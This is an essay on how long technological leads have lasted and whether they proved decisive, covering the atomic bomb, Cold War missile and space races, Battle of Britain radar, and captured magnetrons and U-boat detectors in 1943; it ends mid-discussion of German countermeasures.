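# Short-Lived Technological Leads in History and Whether They Proved Decisive

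## What a technological lead is and what is thought to make one last

A technological lead is a working capability that a rival lacks and cannot yet counter. Great powers have held many such leads, but seldom for long. In 1940 Britain used a radar-guided air defence system against the German air force that Germany could not match. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental missile in 1957, and the United States followed within about two years. Historians still argue over what these leads changed. Some clearly shaped a battle, and one or two may have ended a war, but a rival that survives the first surprise usually finds a way to counter the new capability.

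Defence planners have a practical interest in how long a technological lead lasts. In 2014 US Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel launched a "third offset strategy" to renew the American edge through robotics, stealth, big data and similar technologies. Mark Brow's *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (2017) cites estimates that the strategy would cost at least $18 billion in its first five years, and asks how long such an edge could last. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same question, because the developers of the most capable systems may be only months ahead of their rivals.

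### When a lead begins and ends

Three dates matter in measuring a technological lead: the first working demonstration, the date the owner has the device in useful numbers, and the date a rival matches or counters it. The lead lasts from possession until the rival matches or counters the device. Both its start and its end can be disputed. Possession, for example, could mean having a single prototype or a full squadron.

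The length of the American lead in the atomic bomb can vary by about a decade depending on the dates chosen. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, a lead of about four years. But the 1949 test did not give the Soviet Union the means to strike American cities. American analysts learned only in 1954, to their surprise, that the Soviet Union had a long-range jet bomber, the M-4, and Soviet intercontinental missiles entered service around 1960. If the lead is counted until the Soviet Union had that ability, it lasted roughly nine to fifteen years. Even in 1960, by Brow's figures, the Soviet Union had 354 strategic warheads and the United States had 3,127.

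Brow still dates the end of the lead to 1949, because he thinks the weapon is so destructive that nobody can speak of an advantage once two states have it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, thinks that the United States may have held a decisive military advantage until 1949 and "for some time thereafter". Bostrom's looser dating seems better for the military lead, because a government weighing war in 1950 would have cared a lot about who could deliver how many bombs. The monopoly, meaning a lead in which only one state has the capability at all, certainly ended in 1949.

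How long a lead lasts also depends on the rival. Britain tested a fission bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so the American lead over China lasted nineteen years. Brow advises planners to name the rival before they pay for the advantage, since a lead over a poor state or a terrorist group is easier to gain and lasts longer than one over an equal.

### What a lead can decide

People may call a lead "decisive" because it changed the outcome of a battle or campaign, a war, or the lasting balance of power among states. Radar helped Britain win the air battle of 1940, but the war in Europe went on for almost five more years. Claims about the American atomic monopoly after 1945 mostly concern the balance of power, because no one has used the bomb in war since.

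The greatest of these leads is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". He distinguishes having such an advantage from using it. The nearest historical parallel he offers is the United States between 1945 and 1949, which he calls only vaguely analogous. A lead can therefore be decisive in a war and still fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

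### How rivals end a lead

A technological lead can end when a rival invents the same thing. In the early 1970s, cryptographers in Britain's communications security group worked out two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secrets over an open line. They kept their work secret, but academics found the same ideas independently and announced them in 1976 and 1978.

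A rival may also copy an item that it has captured or bought. China kept silk-making secret for more than two thousand years and punished the export of silkworms with death. According to Bostrom, a Japanese expedition around AD 300 seized silkworm eggs and four girls who knew the craft, and forced the girls to teach it. Spies can steal the knowledge without taking the object, as Soviet agents did when they passed plans out of the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

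A lead can also be ended by a countermeasure, which is equipment or a tactic that cancels a technology without copying it. This can happen while the leader still has the only working example of the technology. A state that cannot afford the leader's weapon may well be able to afford a countermeasure.

Secrecy works against all of these. It can hide how a device works and also the fact that it can exist, which every rival learns once the device appears in public. Alan Brown, an engineer on the first stealth aircraft, thought that secrecy was partly meant to deny an adversary "the knowledge that a problem has been solved". Bostrom points out that imitation does not get steadily easier as the gap widens. A state well behind the frontier may be unable to use what it learns there, much as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front.

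### Bostrom's six races

To gauge how long leads usually last, Bostrom listed six technologies that the Cold War superpowers regarded as strategically important, with the year each state acquired each one and the approximate gap between the leader and its nearest follower.

| Technology | First state | Second state | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
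| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Several warheads on one missile, each with its own target | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. The figures support this, though some need a second look. The lag for the fusion bomb is listed as 36 months, but the dates given, November 1952 for the American test and August 1953 for the Soviet one, are nine months apart, which is the gap Brow reports. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage weapon, the type the Americans had tested in 1952, in November 1955, which gives 36 months. The lag is therefore nine months or three years,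 depending on what counts as a match.

The missile entry raises the same difficulty. Bostrom puts the United States first by four months, which makes sense if he counts from entry into service. Counting from test flights puts the Soviet Union first, because it flew such a missile in August 1957, well before any American one covered the full distance. In human spaceflight, the length of the lead depends on whether suborbital flights count. Alan Shepard's flight of May 1961 did not reach orbit, and John Glenn orbited the Earth in February 1962, ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

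These six races are also not independent. Three of the lags are under five months, and all three come from the rocket competition of 1957 to 1961. The other three are three years or more. The Soviets used versions of a single rocket, the R-7, as the missile and as the launcher for both the satellite and the cosmonaut. Bostrom's range is sound as a rough guide, but it rests on something closer to four cases than six, all between the same two opponents. It also measures only possession, so a lag of 49 months could mean that the leader had two bombs or two hundred in the meantime, with or without a plan for using them.

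Bostrom sees lags shrinking over the very long run, because knowledge travels faster than it did when silk-making was spreading. But he doubts they will disappear. Some projects will always have better staff or better luck, and a rival that has backed the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely.

### Horowitz: money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers one explanation of why some leads last longer than others, which he calls adoption-capacity theory. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that a state that wants a military innovation needs the money to buy or build it and an organisation able to absorb the changes it brings to recruiting, training and operations. According to a book review in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, a state succeeds in adopting an innovation, rather than merely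 attempting to, if it has more of both than the innovation requires.

Horowitz explains the financial and organisational requirements in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The financial requirement depends on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military, since rivals find purely military technology harder to imitate. The organisational requirement depends on how disruptive the innovation is. An innovation is hard to absorb if it changes what an armed force sees as its main task, or if it lowers the standing of the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

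This suggests that a cheap technology that fits existing habits should spread fast and give its inventor only a short lead. One that is expensive, or that requires admirals to abandon the skills that earned them their rank, should spread slowly and reward whoever masters it early. The inventor can itself fail to make the necessary organisational changes. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and at first wanted carriers to supply spotter aircraft for them. The Japanese and American navies transformed war at sea by using carriers as mobile airfields. Britain lost its lead without rivals having to steal the technology or find a counter to it.

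*Revolutions In Military Affairs* (2013), an undergraduate thesis that Horowitz supervised, instead attributes the length of a first mover's advantage to leadership and "doctrinal congruence", in both the first mover and the state trailing it. Its test cases are the aircraft carrier, the submarine and the intercontinental missile.

The most detailed criticism of Horowitz's evidence concerns suicide bombing, which he treats as an innovation like any other. Because it costs little but demands a great deal of an organisation, he expected rigid groups to adopt it less often than flexible ones. He used age as a measure of rigidity and found, in data on 233 terrorist groups, that older groups were less likely to adopt it. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, defended three objections they had raised the year before.

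Gilli and Gilli argue that the management research Horowitz draws on links inflexibility to size at least as much as to age. They also object that he calculated a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, so a group that was founded in 1983 and collapsed within a year counted as 23 years old. His finding was therefore that recently founded groups were more likely to use suicide attacks. Of the 41 groups in his data that did so, 18 were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These groups may have been flexible, or people may have founded them in order to use suicide attacks, and we cannot tell which from his data. Finally, Horowitz assumed that every group had the same interest in the tactic. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group faced, his age variable lost statistical significance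 at the 5 per cent level in seven of nine models.

Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as bases and police stations, so a count of armoured vehicles is a poor measure of incentive. This is a reasonable point, and his critics admit that the measure is imperfect, but his reply does not fix the problem with the founding dates. Horowitz also reran his analysis with a new measure of age, and Gilli and Gilli answered that it still could not distinguish flexible groups from groups founded to use the tactic.

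The dispute is narrow. Gilli and Gilli say that organisational factors matter, and their separate work on drones found that organisational challenges slow the spread of a new weapon. They have weakened one statistical test, on the innovation in Horowitz's book that is least like a radar set or a jet engine. His theory remains a reasonable conjecture for the military cases.

### Brow: four factors and three cases

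Brow, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, started instead with how long leads lasted and looked for factors associated with their duration. His thesis at the School of Advanced Air and Space Studies in Alabama compares early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft on four factors. Political context means the structure of rivalry among states. Scientific and industrial base mostly means resources, which he measures with an index of each state's share of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, energy use and population. Security is the ability to keep a secret. Integration means combining a device with the people, procedures and other equipment that make it useful, and with a strategy.

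He credits Britain with about nine months of advantage from radar in 1940 and the United States with four years from the atomic bomb. The advantage from stealth lasted by far the longest, and how he dates it shows how much judgement such figures involve.

A stealth aircraft is one whose shape and materials return very little of a radar's signal. Engineers long thought the idea hopeless because the distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross section, a measure of how strongly it reflects the signal. Halving the cross section shortens that distance by only about 16 per cent. To cut the distance to a tenth, designers must make the reflection ten thousand times weaker. In 1974 engineers at Lockheed began to work out how flat, angled panels could produce reductions on roughly that scale. A paper by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev,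 which US intelligence had translated in 1971, helped Lockheed win the contract. Its engineers worked in secrecy from 1976, and the Pentagon did not reveal the resulting aircraft, the F-117, until November 1988. In the 1991 war against Iraq, F-117s carrying precision-guided bombs made up 2.5 per cent of the force and attacked 31 per cent of the first day's targets.

Brow dates the start of the American stealth advantage to the mid-1980s, when American intelligence had become confident that any Soviet stealth programme was still in its infancy. He dates its end to 2002 because a Washington research institute, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, then issued its first public papers on "anti-access" strategies, the layered defences with which China and Russia meant to keep American forces at a distance. The date does not mark any event involving a stealth aircraft. He concludes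 that the advantage lasted "nearly twenty years".

Other dates are just as defensible. Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in March 1999, eight years after the aircraft proved effective over Iraq, but Brow discounts this because F-117s had flown the same routes for days. If a match requires a rival's own stealth aircraft, the lead ran past thirty years, since the Chinese and Russian fighters were still in development when he wrote. Against states such as Libya, the lead had not ended. Lockheed designed the aircraft for use against the Soviet Union, but its advantage there was never tested, so Brow calls that part of the advantage speculative. The radar figure is also uncertain, because Britain's own dates for the Battle of Britain cover less than four months.

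In his comparison, Brow gives most weight to integration and an unstable political context. He ranks resources lower because any serious competitor must have them, and secrecy lower because it adds only a little time. He may be right about secrecy, but his other conclusions are less secure than he suggests. He considers integration the key to both British radar, the shortest advantage he studies, and American stealth, the longest, so it can hardly explain why an advantage lasts. It seems much more likely to explain how a device comes to produce results. He also applies "unstable context" both to 1930s Europe, with its many competing powers, and to the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had no equal. The lack of a rival would be enough to explain why the stealth advantage lasted so long.

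Brow's remark that states with very unequal resources "will always cede the technological edge" is also hard to reconcile with his own numbers. The United States scored 0.38 on his index at the end of the Second World War and the Soviet Union 0.122 in 1946, a gap of three to one, yet the Soviet Union matched the atomic bomb within four years. In 1940 Germany scored 0.171 to Britain's 0.094 and still lost the contest in air defence. With four factors and only three cases, almost any ranking could be made to fit. Brow's most useful claim may be that the length of an advantage depends primarily on the adversary's ability to match it.

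The well-known cases also have a selection problem that more careful dating would not fix. Brow picked radar, the bomb and stealth because they were compelling, and Bostrom picked races that the superpowers thought important. Historians write about devices that worked, in wars that mattered, between states rich enough to leave good archives. They are unlikely to have written much about a secret weapon that gave an army six months' superiority but made no difference. This selection probably makes leads look more decisive than they usually are. It may also make them look shorter, because great powers are the rivals most able to catch up. The share of famous leads that proved decisive is therefore weak evidence of whether the next one will be. The individual cases can still show how a lead produced a result or failed to.

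## Radar in the Battle of Britain: equipment joined to a system of control

In the summer of 1940 the German air force, the Luftwaffe, tried to destroy Fighter Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that defended Britain from air attack. Germany needed control of the air over southern England before it could invade. Fighter Command survived, and many accounts credit radar. Britain's lead lay in a system that turned radar echoes into orders for fighter pilots quickly enough to be useful. Germany also had radar, and its sets were better in some respects.

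### How radar finds an aircraft

A radar transmitter sends out a short pulse of radio waves, and a receiver picks up any echo from an aircraft. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the distance to the aircraft is the speed of light multiplied by the delay between pulse and echo, divided by two because the pulse goes out and back. An aircraft 80 miles away returns an echo in a little under a thousandth of a second.

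The principle behind radar was discovered in Germany, where Heinrich Hertz found in the 1880s that objects reflect radio waves. In 1904 Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a device for preventing ship collisions on the Rhine. British work on radar began only around 1935. According to Brow, researchers under the physicist Robert Watson-Watt were trying to show that a radio "death ray" would not work when they found that aircraft disturbed radio waves.

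The result was Chain Home, a line of coastal stations that Weapons and Warfare's *German Würzburg Radar* counts at 21 in July 1940. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* explains how a station worked. Its fixed aerials hung from steel towers 110 metres high and lit up a wide stretch of sky at once, like a floodlight. An operator saw each echo as a blip on a screen marked in miles, which gave the range. She then turned a dial until the blip vanished, which gave the bearing, and repeated the process with a second set of aerials so that a calculating machine could work out the height.

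These stations had serious weaknesses, which Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, listed in his official report, *The Battle of Britain* (1946). He put their average range at about 80 miles, though it could reach nearly 200 in the best conditions. The stations missed aircraft below 1,000 feet, and their estimates of how many aircraft were coming were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400 per cent. About thirty smaller stations, called Chain Home Low, covered the gap near the surface with a narrow rotating beam, but could not measure height. Both kinds faced out to sea, so radar could not follow a raid once it had crossed the coast.

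### One raid through the system

The historian Derek Wood described a typical raid in a talk published in *The Battle Re-Thought* (Probert and Cox, 1991). A Chain Home station first detects the bombers while they are still gaining height over France, when nobody in Britain can tell where they will go or whether they will split up. The station reports their range, position and height to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, Bentley Priory.

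The filter room was needed because several radar stations would report the same aircraft in slightly different places. In early trials the plotted tracks had looked like a spider's web. Staff merged the duplicates, discarded tracks that were obviously false and gave each raid a number that stayed with it. They also had to tell enemy aircraft from British ones, which Dowding called their most difficult and most important task. Liaison officers from the RAF's other commands told them where British aircraft were flying. During 1940 a device that altered an aircraft's echo in a recognisable way also became generally available.

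Staff then passed the cleaned track by telephone to the operations rooms of Fighter Command, its regional groups and their sectors. In each room, plotters placed counters on a large map. The counters came in three colours, one for each five-minute period, and the plotters removed them after 15 minutes so that old positions did not mislead anyone. Every room used the same grid, in which a letter and four digits identified a single square kilometre.

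The Observer Corps took over at the coast. Its some 30,000 members watched the sky and reported what they saw to their own centres. At night, or when aircraft flew above cloud, they had only the sound of engines to go on, which Dowding found too inaccurate for interception.

Dowding thought it impossible to control tactics from one headquarters, so he did not try to direct the fighting himself. His staff identified raids and assigned doubtful ones to a group. The group commander decided which sector should meet the raid and with how many fighters, and the sector commander chose the squadrons and guided them. A squadron at "readiness" had to be able to take off within five minutes, and one at "stand-by" within two.

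To guide his fighters, the sector commander needed to know their position as well as the enemy's. Selected fighters therefore sent out an automatic radio signal for 15 seconds in every minute. Two or three ground stations took bearings on it, and the fighter's position was where the bearings crossed. The controller could then radio the pilots a course. Once their leader saw the enemy he took charge, and the controller took over again to bring them home. The Germans sometimes overheard these orders. When Dowding suspected that they were using the heights mentioned, he had controllers give a false figure, so that an order to fly at 18,000 feet meant 21,000. More than once German fighters arrived to dive on a British patrol and were themselves attacked from above.

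Much of the control system was older than radar. In 1918 Major-General E. B. Ashmore gave London gridded maps, standard counters and a reporting procedure, and he also founded the Observer Corps. *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007) treats the handling of information, rather than the radar set, as the key to the system. Britain could use radar quickly because it already had a system for handling reports, which the historian John Ferris, quoted in Airminded's *The widening margin*, calls "ideally preadapted to radar".

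### What the warning was worth in minutes

Dowding gives the main German bombers a speed of "something over 250 m.p.h." At 250 miles per hour, a bomber detected at Chain Home's average range of 80 miles would reach the coast in about 19 minutes. London lay roughly 50 miles inland on the likely routes, another 12 minutes away, for a total of about 31 minutes.

The warning time had to cover both the reporting delay and the fighters' climb. According to History Learning Site, the two main British fighters, the Spitfire and the Hurricane, needed 13 and 16 minutes respectively to take off and reach 20,000 feet. The reporting delay is less certain. Airminded cites a range of 2.5 to 5 minutes for the response time of London's defences in 1918, and five minutes is a cautious allowance for 1940.

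| Minutes | Radar, 80 miles out | Sound mirrors, 25 miles out | Observers on the coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers' flight to London after detection | 31 | 18 | 12 |
| Reporting and orders | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Spitfire's take-off and climb | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Spitfire's margin | 13 in hand | 0 | 6 late |
| Hurricane's margin | 10 in hand | 3 late | 9 late |

The sound mirrors were large concrete dishes that focused engine noise. The Air Ministry had bought land for a chain of them before radar made them pointless. A range of 25 miles is a generous estimate for the mirrors. On these assumptions, only radar of the three would have let fighters meet the bombers before they reached London. With observers alone, the fighters would have reached their height only in time to attack the bombers on the way home.

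These figures are rough. Bombers in formation would usually have flown below their top speed, giving the defenders more time, but the fastest German bomber, the Junkers 88, at about 290 miles per hour, would have cut the Spitfire's margin to nine minutes. The reporting delay may also have been shorter. MiGFlug's *The Radar Wall That Won the Battle of Britain* claims that as little as four minutes could pass between the first blip and fighters climbing, which seems very optimistic for an ordinary raid.

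Without early warning, the RAF would have had to keep fighters in the air all day. Dowding reports that some squadrons were flying a combined 50 or 60 hours a day at the height of the battle. Spread over about thirteen hours of September daylight, 60 hours would have kept fewer than five of a squadron's aircraft in the air at any moment, while large raids involved hundreds of aircraft. Radar let the same pilots wait on the ground and go up together. Late in the battle, some German aircraft flew so high that the stations missed them or reported them too late. Dowding then had to order standing patrols, and he wrote that this "cut at the roots" of his system.

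Haynes, a publisher of popular histories, says that by the end of the battle the RAF was often intercepting more than 90 per cent of raids, compared with a typical 30 per cent that spring in France, where it had no such system. The squadrons in France were also retreating from airfield to airfield, which must explain some of the gap.

### Better German sets, and no system

Germany's early-warning radar, Freya, was working by 1938. It was mobile, and its shorter wavelength, about 2.4 metres against 12, made it more accurate than Chain Home. A second set, Würzburg, first demonstrated in July 1939, aimed anti-aircraft guns. NSARC's *German WW2 Radar* (2009) gives it a range of 29 kilometres and says it could measure distance to within about 25 metres. Brow concludes that German radars were smaller, more accurate, more mobile and longer-ranged than the British ones. His own figures contradict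 the last point, at least for early warning: he puts Freya's range at 40 to 75 kilometres (25 to 47 miles), well short of Chain Home's average of 80 miles.

Germany did not build a comparable control system because it did not expect to need one. Its planners planned for quick offensives and gave early warning no priority over other uses of radar such as navigation. British planners remembered the bombing of London in the First World War and had a single problem to solve. German radar crews did pass information to fighters, but no central command collected it, so each unit depended on what its own radar detected. Only eight Freya stations were operating when war broke out. The Luftwaffe also divided its aircraft among several mixed commands, whereas Dowding controlled the fighters, guns, balloons and observers for the whole country.

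Money does not explain the difference between Britain and Germany. Brow cites a figure of about £5 million for Chain Home and Chain Home Low up to December 1940, roughly half the price of a battleship. Germany was outspending Britain on arms and could have afforded that. In the terms of Horowitz's theory, it had the financial capacity to adopt radar-directed defence but no reason to reorganise its air force around it.

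### What the Germans knew

German intelligence saw parts of the British system but did not understand it as a whole. In the summer of 1939 an airship flew along the British coast to record radio signals. According to one account that Brow reports, its receivers were tuned to the short wavelengths that German sets used and so missed Chain Home. According to another, the Germans detected the 12-metre signals, but General Wolfgang Martini, who ran the Luftwaffe's signals service, could not believe that anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar. In July 1940 the Luftwaffe's chief of intelligence, Colonel Josef Schmid, issued a survey of British air strength that did not mention the radar network.

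The Luftwaffe nevertheless attacked the stations in August and severely damaged three in the south of England. Ventnor, on the Isle of Wight, was out of action longest. According to Dowding, the worst damage took about a month to repair, although the station was working at reduced efficiency in half that time. The stations were difficult targets because their equipment sat in huts beneath the masts, and a pilot diving on them met a maze of wires and tended to veer away. When bombs hit the station at Poling, the RAF had a mobile set running in nearby woods within about a day and a half. Its signal was weaker, but Martini's listeners across the Channel heard transmissions again and concluded that the chain was intact.

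On 15 August Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, doubted that there was "any point in continuing attacks on radar sites", because he believed that none of those attacked had been put out of action. The RAF Museum blames his inability to understand what radar did. This seems only part of the explanation, since he was also acting on false reports of the damage. If he had known that the Ventnor station was out of action, and that a gap there would leave fighters on the ground, he might well have continued the attacks.

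### Did radar decide the battle?

Sir William Sholto Douglas, who succeeded Dowding, said that Britain might never have won the battle without the radar chain. Dowding similarly wrote that the system's warnings "could have been obtained by no other means". Neither man claimed that radar was enough on its own, and there are at least four other explanations of the result.

The supply of aircraft also mattered. At the start of the war British factories were making about four Hurricanes and Spitfires a day. The Royal Air Force puts production from June to October 1940 at around 2,000, or about 13 a day, and improvised depots west of London repaired damaged aircraft. Without this production and repair, Fighter Command could not have replaced its losses. But Dowding says that after May aircraft were no longer his main worry. He was running out of pilots, who took about a year to train, and by September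 he was moving them from squadrons in quieter areas to those around London. Radar helped more with the shortage of pilots, because it spared them a great deal of flying.

Another explanation is that Germany switched its attacks from airfields to London at the wrong time. Dowding thought the damage to airfields and their communications was serious and that the Germans "luckily" moved on before its cumulative effect showed. The historian Stephen Bungay disagrees, arguing that the Luftwaffe never came close to its aim and closed only one of the vital sector stations, Biggin Hill, and only for a few hours on a single day.

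*Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain* (Fagan, Horwood and colleagues, 2020) tries to estimate how different German choices would have changed Britain's chance of winning. The researchers drew days at random from the actual fighting, allowing repeats, to assemble thousands of alternative campaigns. To represent a different German choice, they made the days that resembled it more likely to be drawn. According to a University of York summary, if Britain's real chance of winning was 50 per cent, an earlier start combined with heavier attacks on airfields would have reduced it to below 10 per cent. If it was 98 per cent, it would have fallen to 34 per cent.

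These large effects suggest that radar did not guarantee a British victory. But the method assumes that the days were statistically alike, so it cannot easily capture the cumulative damage that worried Dowding. Chain Home was also operating on every day in the sample, so the study cannot show what would have happened without it.

The short range of Germany's best fighter, the Messerschmitt 109, also helped Britain. It could reach London from France with only about ten minutes left for combat, and could not reach the north at all. On 15 August the Luftwaffe sent bombers to Yorkshire and Newcastle with longer-ranged but clumsier escorts, and lost so heavily that it did not try again. Dowding could therefore rest tired squadrons in the north. The 109's range confined the main daylight battle to south-east England, but the RAF still had to find the raids there.

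The last rival explanation is that Germany could not have invaded anyway, because the Royal Navy would have destroyed its transports. Fagan and colleagues accept that the navy was a mortal threat to any invasion fleet, and think Germany could realistically have won, at best, a brief period of air superiority, followed by a new battle over the landings. Dowding's claim that England would have been invaded had the fighters failed is therefore too strong. Fagan and colleagues still conclude that Fighter Command's success made an invasion much less likely.

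Radar was probably decisive for the air campaign in the sense that, without it, Fighter Command would have had to fight much more wastefully and would have needed pilots it did not have. Radar would have failed without the aircraft, the airfields and the men, so it does not deserve sole credit. The case that it decided the war is much weaker, since it depends on an invasion that might never have sailed or might have failed at sea.

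### How long the lead lasted

Brow's estimate of about nine months for the British advantage is hard to tie to particular events. Germany built radar-directed fighter defences once British bombers gave it a reason to. By early 1942, according to Weapons and Warfare, a belt of stations ran from Denmark into France, and German crews used Freya to find night bombers and Würzburg to guide fighters to them. Germany therefore took at most about a year and a half to match the British system after July 1940, when that system was ready to meet a full-scale attack. Even then, each German station could control only one fighter at a time, whereas Wood says that a British sector could handle up to six squadrons. Guiding fighters in the dark, however, required much more precision.

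The Luftwaffe had found a countermeasure by October 1940, when it switched mainly to bombing at night. Sector controllers could bring a fighter near a bomber in the dark, but the pilot usually could not see it. Night defence became effective only with the Beaufighter, which carried its own radar, and with later short-wave sets. No. 604 Squadron shot down its first aircraft with a radar-equipped Beaufighter on 19 November. Night bombing therefore limited the lead to the months from July to October 1940, roughly the period in which Germany was preparing to invade.

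## Centimetric radar and Window in 1943: devices that were revealed by use

Germany's switch to night bombing ended Britain's lead of 1940. By 1942 Britain was bombing Germany at night, and British scientists had two devices that could help its bombers. One was radar on a wavelength of about ten centimetres, compact enough for an aircraft to carry. The other, code-named Window, was strips of metal foil that filled enemy radar screens with false echoes. Neither could stay secret once it was in use, because a radar set would sooner or later come down in a wrecked bomber and anyone in Germany could pick the foil up off the ground.

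### The cavity magnetron and the Tizard Mission

Most radar in 1940 worked on wavelengths of half a metre or more, because engineers had no good way of generating shorter waves at high power. John Randall and Harry Boot of Birmingham University solved this with the cavity magnetron, a copper block with a hole through the middle and a ring of smaller cavities opening on to it. A heated central rod gives off electrons. A voltage pulls them outwards while a magnet bends their paths, so they sweep past the mouths of the cavities. This makes the cavities resonate at a frequency fixed by their size, much as a bottle sounds a note when someone blows across its neck. Researchers in several countries had similar ideas, but the Birmingham design was the first high-power version that a factory could easily reproduce.

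The first magnetron was a laboratory device that needed a large electromagnet. According to the IET, a British engineering institution, staff at the General Electric Company's Wembley laboratories heard of it in April 1940 and turned it into a sealed valve with a permanent magnet. They tested the prototype on 29 June.

Short waves allow a small aerial to produce a narrow radar beam, which can pick out a small object, such as a submarine's conning tower, or tell a town from the fields around it. The beam's width in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial. An aerial 90 centimetres across, which fits under an aircraft, produces a beam about 8 degrees wide at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. To get the same beam at 1.5 metres, the wavelength of the RAF's earlier airborne sets, the aerial would have to be more than 13 metres across.

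In September 1940 the chemist Sir Henry Tizard led a mission to the United States that carried a magnetron and British research on subjects including jet engines and the atomic bomb. According to Imperial War Museums, the mission showed the magnetron to American scientists on 28 September. The Science Museum's *1940s The Cavity Magnetron* describes the magnetron as offered in exchange for financial and industrial support. Within weeks Bell Laboratories had the prototype and was making the first 30 copies. Hackaday's *Hacking When It Counts* (2018) puts eventual American production at one million. A new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which employed 4,000 people at its peak, designed radar sets around the magnetron.

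Britain thus gave up its monopoly to a country that was not yet in the war. It lost little, because the United States was not the rival that mattered, and gained manufacturing capacity that it lacked. The main risk was that more people now knew the secret.

### H2S and the crash near Rotterdam

H2S was a radar carried by bombers that scanned the ground below with a rotating aerial. Buildings reflect much of the pulse back to the aircraft and water reflects it away, so towns appeared bright on the screen and lakes and rivers dark. Crews could use it through cloud and at any distance from home. Oboe, a more accurate system that guided aircraft by signals from stations in England, reached only as far as the Ruhr.

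The objection to flying H2S over Germany was that the magnetron's copper block would probably survive a crash and show German engineers how to build one. Alan Blumlein, one of the engineers who developed H2S, favoured the klystron, an alternative valve that was easier to destroy but gave less power. The RAF's Coastal Command had the most to lose from a capture, because its planned new radar against submarines also used the magnetron. The government nevertheless allowed bombers to carry the magnetron. They first used H2S in action on 30 January 1943, and a Stirling carrying a set crashed near Rotterdam on the night of 2 February.

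*The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) follows the minutes of the committee that Germany set up to study the wreck. At its first meeting, on 22 February, the committee decided to build six exact copies of the set, so that British and German parts would be interchangeable. The committee also ordered a receiver called Naxos to detect the British signals. Naxos needed an aerial, a crystal detector and an amplifier, and was much simpler than a radar because it did not have to generate microwaves.

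By 17 March, about six weeks after the crash, the engineers had a working magnetron to compare with the British one. Production was much slower, and in June the two firms involved were making five or six a week. Test flights of the first copied H2S had begun by late June, but in July the committee heard that its range was only 6 kilometres, when at least 20 should have been possible. Around the start of September, bombing destroyed the part of the factory that made most of the magnetrons, and in December output was five a month. Test sets of a lighter German design, called Berlin, existed by February 1944. It came into use later that year, when the Luftwaffe could do little with it.

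Germany therefore needed about six weeks to copy the valve and more than a year to field a radar that used it. Bauer blames the delay on bombing and a shortage of engineers rather than a lack of skill. This seems right, though he also shows that Germany started out behind in crystal detectors and test equipment.

Bomber Command got less from H2S in these months than it had hoped. The Government of Canada's *The Bomber War*, part of the official history of its air force, reports that fewer than a third of the attackers at Munich and Stuttgart seem to have come within three miles of the aiming point. In April the target-marking crews mistook an asylum for the Skoda works at Pilsen, seven miles away. At the port of Stettin, where the coastline showed clearly on radar, 81 per cent of the bombing photographs were within three miles of the aiming point. The radar officer at Bomber Command headquarters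 pointed out that the designers had meant H2S to find a built-up area, not a point inside one.

### Centimetric radar against the U-boats

German submarines, or U-boats, travelled mostly on the surface because they had to run their diesel engines to charge their batteries. From early 1941 British aircraft hunted them with radar on a wavelength of 1.5 metres. The Germans captured one of these sets in spring 1942 and by that summer had tested Metox, a simple receiver that picked up the radar at about six miles, so the U-boat could dive before the aircraft arrived. The physicist Bernard Lovell, who worked on the British sets, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that attacks then fell "to almost nothing". Merchant ship losses reached about half a million tons a month the following winter.

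Metox could not receive wavelengths below 60 centimetres, so it could not detect Coastal Command's new ten-centimetre radar, which crews began operating in the first week of March 1943. The radar had arrived late, and in a 1945 account reproduced by the Signals Museum, radar scientists complained that the RAF's insistence on extra features had delayed the work. It was also scarce, with only two Wellingtons of the new type at the end of January.

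Some U-boat commanders realised almost at once that the Allies had a new radar. On 7 March 1943 the commander of U-156 signalled, "A new kind of radar, Metox is useless." His superiors spent the next six months on other explanations. OP-20-G, the US Navy's codebreaking branch, was reading their signals and recorded these explanations in *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*.

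The Germans first supposed that the radar pulses had become inaudible in the operator's headphones, so they added a visual indicator to Metox. By chance, some Allied aircraft in the Mediterranean were using inaudible pulses, and the indicator detected them, which seems to have persuaded German experts for a couple of months that they had solved the problem. They also suspected infra-red detectors, because crews had reported a dull red glow from attacking aircraft, and covered boats with special paint. In the summer they decided that aircraft were homing on radiation from Metox itself, and they banned the device in mid-August. The Allies had investigated homing on Metox but had given up the idea as impractical.

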